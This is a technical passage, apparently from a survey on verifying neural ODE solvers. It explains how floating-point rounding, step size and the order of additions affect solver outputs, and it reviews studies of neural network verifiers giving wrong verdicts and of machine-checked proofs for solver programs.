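Training can keep $\mu$ small or negative. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) constructs vector fields that contract whatever their weights are, with distances measured by the sum of the coordinate differences or by the largest one. The second choice suits box-shaped input and safe sets. Contraction makes all solutions approach each other. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit what the model can represent, though they expect a finite $T$ and a tunable contraction rate to keep the solutions from merging.

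A solver can be safe even when the budget fails, because the true error may be much smaller than the bound. But sometimes the failure reflects a real disagreement between the flow and the solver, as in the decay model trained with a single Euler step. The flow cleared the classifier's threshold by only 0.028, while the bound on the error of that step is $0.632^2\times 1.1/2 \approx 0.22$. The flow's "high" verdict therefore can't be assumed to hold for the solver, which in fact returns "low".

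## Floating-point rounding in the deployed solver

A solver map is a function on real numbers, but a computer stores each number in 32 or 16 bits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The deployed program therefore differs from both the exact flow and the solver map. Its output depends on the number format, the order of the operations and sometimes the hardware.

Rounding to the nearest floating-point number changes a value by at most a fixed fraction $u$ of its size, as *Round-Off Errors*, a set of course notes, derives. This fraction is $2^{-24}$, or about $6\times10^{-8}$, in 32-bit arithmetic and $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005, in the standard 16-bit format. An Euler step in the program computes

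$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h f(x_n) + r_n, \qquad \|r_n\| \le uX + h\varphi,$$

where $X$ bounds the size of the state and $\varphi$ bounds the rounding error in evaluating $f$. The term $uX$ comes from adding the small update to the much larger state, and it does not shrink with $h$.

### Why smaller steps stop helping

When Euler's method with step size $h$ solves $dx/dt = -x$ from $x(0) = 1$ to time 1, its truncation error, the distance between the solver map and the flow, is about $0.18h$. Each rounding changes the state by at most $u$ times its current value, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. Later steps shrink that error by the same factor as the state, so each rounding contributes at most $0.37u$ to the output. Over $1/h$ steps in 32-bit arithmetic, the total rounding error can reach about $2.2\times10^{-8}/h$.

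The sum of the truncation error and the rounding bound is smallest at $h = \sqrt{2u} \approx 0.00035$, or about 2,900 steps, where it is 0.00013. At $h = 10^{-6}$ the truncation error is only $1.8\times10^{-7}$, but the rounding bound is 0.022. RK4's truncation error falls to the level of rounding in far fewer steps. With ten steps it is $3.3\times10^{-7}$, about as large as the rounding error that ten additions can cause.

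The actual rounding error is often smaller than the bound, because roundings up and down partly cancel. *Round-off Error Analysis of Explicit One-Step Numerical Integration Methods* (Boldo, Faissole and Chapoutot, 2017) credits Henrici (1963) with a probabilistic result in which the error grows only as the square root of the number of steps. A certificate can't rely on this, because the roundings can all go the same way. The table shows Euler's method on the same equation with every number stored in 16 bits. The exact flow returns 0.3679.

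| Step size | Steps | Output in real numbers | Output in 16-bit arithmetic | Error in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3487 | 0.3489 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.3660 | 0.3662 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.3774 | 0.0096 |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | 0.3678 | 1.0000 | 0.63 |

Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.00049 apart. At a step size of $h = 0.001$, a state between 0.5 and 0.73 should fall by 1.0 to 1.5 of these gaps per step, but rounding makes it fall by exactly one gap for 474 consecutive steps. At $h = 0.0002$, the first update is less than half a gap, so the state stays at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the state also stays at 1 when $h = 10^{-8}$.

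### Different steps and different sums

Rounding can also change which steps the solver takes. In the decay example with the halving solver, the error estimate for a start at 1 exactly equals the tolerance, so rounding may determine whether the solver accepts the step. The two outcomes differ by 0.00012, about 2,000 times $u$ in 32-bit arithmetic. Strict tolerances make this more common because, for states near 1, an error estimate computed by subtracting two 32-bit states is mostly rounding noise once the tolerance is around $10^{-7}$.

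Even a fixed-step solver can take the wrong number of steps. Suppose a program adds 0.1 to its clock after each step and stops once the clock reaches 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, ten additions give slightly more than 1, so the program takes ten steps. In 64-bit arithmetic they give 0.9999999999999999, so it takes an eleventh, and the output for $dx/dt = -x$ changes from 0.349 to 0.314. Counting the steps with an integer avoids this.

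The order of additions also affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ differ in the last digit. A network layer adds up hundreds of products, and the order can change with the processor, the software library and the batch size. Two machines with the same weights and solver settings can therefore return slightly different outputs. If the solver is chaotic, the difference can grow large. The Euler solver for the logistic equation with $h = 3$ roughly doubles small errors at every step, so a 32-bit rounding error can become as large as the state itself after about 25 steps.

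### Wrong verdicts on ordinary networks

Rounding can make a verifier's verdict wrong in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic may produce a false proof, or the proof may hold for the network in exact real arithmetic but not for the deployed program. The evidence comes from ordinary networks, but it is relevant here because an unrolled fixed-step solver is also an ordinary network.

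In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran them with five implementations of the convolution layers, all available in PyTorch. For each dataset, they took 32 images that the verifier had certified and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove robustness. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation (16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10), they found a perturbed image within the certified range that the running network misclassified.

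These failures happened where the certificate had almost no margin. The largest gap in class scores that the final search overcame was 0.00032. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness happened to act as a margin. That looseness did not protect CROWN on networks that Jia and Rinard built to make its certificates fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations on unaltered test images, so certificates can fail without dimming.

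In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can return. They prove that the first does not imply the second. For example, interval arithmetic with outward rounding always encloses the exact sum of a list of numbers, but it can miss the floating-point sum a program gets by adding them in a different order.

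Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depends on numerical precision or the order of additions. One altered network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of the test images correctly with a batch size of 1 and 98.11% with a batch size of 10. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the altered behaviour in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest order-dependent one. The eight verifiers included DeepPoly, the source of the linear bounds in GAINS, but not GAINS itself.

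Because these networks were built to deceive, the results are weak evidence of how often certificates fail for networks built in good faith. They matter most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed program adds in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. Slides from Continental (2026) list as upcoming work a verifier from the same project that handles changes in the order of addition.

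In the most recent test of current tools, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) compared their verifier, JET, with four others on nine problems from a benchmark for checking verifiers. JET uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding on graphics processors. Tsao and Talbot set a limit of five minutes per problem and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that many tools run first.

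On two of the problems, alpha-beta-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT reported the property as proved, although JET and two other tools found counterexamples. On one of these problems, alpha-beta-CROWN gave the wrong result only when run on a CPU. PyRAT's other version, which rounds outwards, gave no wrong results but finished only one problem.

JET gave no wrong answers either, but it timed out on seven of the nine problems. Both of its answers were counterexamples, so it proved no properties in the test. In its competition settings, alpha-beta-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full benchmark. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the wrong verdicts, but they did not isolate it from other possible causes, such as a bug.

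Another option is to verify the network's code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers for this purpose and notes that earlier tests found high rates of incorrect results in some settings.

### Proofs about solver programs

Boldo and colleagues bound the distance between a program and its solver map. They cover Euler's method, the midpoint method and RK4 with a constant step, in 64-bit arithmetic, on the one-variable equation $dx/dt = \lambda x$. When the step is small enough for the method to be stable, one step adds a rounding error of at most $11.01u$, $28.01u$ or $194u$, respectively, times the magnitude of the current state, where $u$ is now $2^{-53}$. RK4 has the largest constant because its formula for one step has more than 60 operations.

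The total rounding error grows in proportion to the number of steps. For $\lambda = -1$ and ten RK4 steps of 0.1, the bound is about $2.4\times10^{-13}$ of the output, excluding truncation error. *Round-off error and exceptional behavior analysis of explicit Runge-Kutta methods* (2019), by the same researchers, adds underflow and overflow, where numbers become too small or too large for the format. Faissole (2023) extends the rounding analysis to linear systems with several variables and checks it in the proof assistant Coq, which verifies every step of a formal proof.

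Immler's verified solver, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, computes a set that contains the exact ODE solution. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) lists it among earlier work, along with his formally verified computation of enclosures for ODE solutions. Because the containment proof is machine-checked, the solver can be used to verify the exact flow. The proof does not cover a separate deployed program that runs RK4 in 32-bit arithmetic.

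Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, connect all three objects. Their C program solves the equation of a frictionless spring in 32-bit arithmetic. It takes 1,000 steps of size 1/32 from one starting state, with a second-order method called leapfrog. The proof in Coq has three links:

1. The C program carries out exactly the floating-point operations of a short mathematical model.
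2. Each step of that model is within $1.4\times10^{-7}$ of the same step in real numbers.
3. Each step in real numbers is within $h^3 \approx 3.1\times10^{-5}$ of the exact solution that starts from the same point.

Each step multiplies existing errors by at most 1.0000039. Over 1,000 steps, truncation contributes at most 0.0306 to the error and rounding at most 0.00014, and the proved bound on the total is 0.0308. The rounding bound requires the state to stay below 1.0041 in size, but the state's size also depends on the rounding. Kellison and Appel handle this circular dependence by induction over the steps. A verifier can prove in a similar way that a solver stays within a chosen distance of the flow.

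Earlier work made a similar connection for a partial differential equation, the wave equation. *Formal Proof of a Wave Equation Resolution Scheme* (2010) bounds the truncation error of a method for solving it and notes that this bound alone does not guarantee a correct program. According to Kellison and Appel, *Trusting Computations* (2012) extends the analysis to the rounding error and the C code.

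None of these proofs covers a neural vector field, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no published machine-checked proof for a solver program that uses one. Kellison and Appel write that their error analysis works for any equation with a Lipschitz constant, but that applying it to another equation or solver would take substantial effort. A proof for a network would also need a rounding bound for every layer and a bound on error growth that doesn't rely on the equation being linear.

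### Rounding as an extra margin

To include rounding in a certificate, a verifier can add it to the local error. Spijker (1996) treats both as the same kind of perturbation of a Runge–Kutta step. For Euler's method with one-sided constant $\mu > 0$, the earlier bound on the distance from the flow then becomes

$$\left(\frac{hM}{2} + \varphi + \frac{uX}{h}\right)\frac{e^{\mu T}-1}{\mu},$$

where $M$ bounds the second derivative of the solutions. The constants have to hold at the states the program visits. A smaller step reduces the first term and increases the last, while the error from evaluating $f$ stays the same.

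This example uses the classifier from the margin budget, with $h = 0.01$, $L = 4$ and $\mu = 0.5$, where truncation left a margin of 0.222 in the class scores. We assume that $X = 10$ and that $\varphi$ is $5\times10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and grows in proportion to $u$. The last column shows how much of the 0.222 margin remains.

| Arithmetic | Score error from rounding | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
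| 32-bit throughout | 0.0003 | 0.222 |
| 16-bit for $f$, 32-bit for the state | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 16-bit throughout | 2.1 | none |

Keeping the state in 32 bits saves the certificate because $h$ scales down the errors in $f$ before they reach the state.

The bound $\varphi$ can also cover changes in the order of additions. For a sum of $m$ products $w_i x_i$, the rounding error is at most about $mu\sum_i |w_i x_i|$ in any order. If a network contains huge weights that nearly cancel, this bound becomes large and the certificate fails, as it should. But the bound does not cover every fast convolution algorithm. Winograd convolution, for example, computes different products and was involved in 32 of the 82 failures that Jia and Rinard found.

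An adaptive solver now needs a minimum step size as well as a maximum one, because the rounding term grows as the steps shrink. Within these limits, the bound holds even if rounding changes the step sequence. When the certificate is for the solver map instead, as in GAINS, the verifier must enlarge its boxes by the rounding error of each step and widen its bounds on the error estimate. The graph then contains both branches wherever rounding could change a decision.

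A guessed safety margin is not enough to cover rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against proving robustness for perturbations up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999 as a precaution. Without a proved bound on the rounding error, nobody knows whether the margin is large enough, and a network can scale its scores so that a tiny rounding error becomes a large change in the output.
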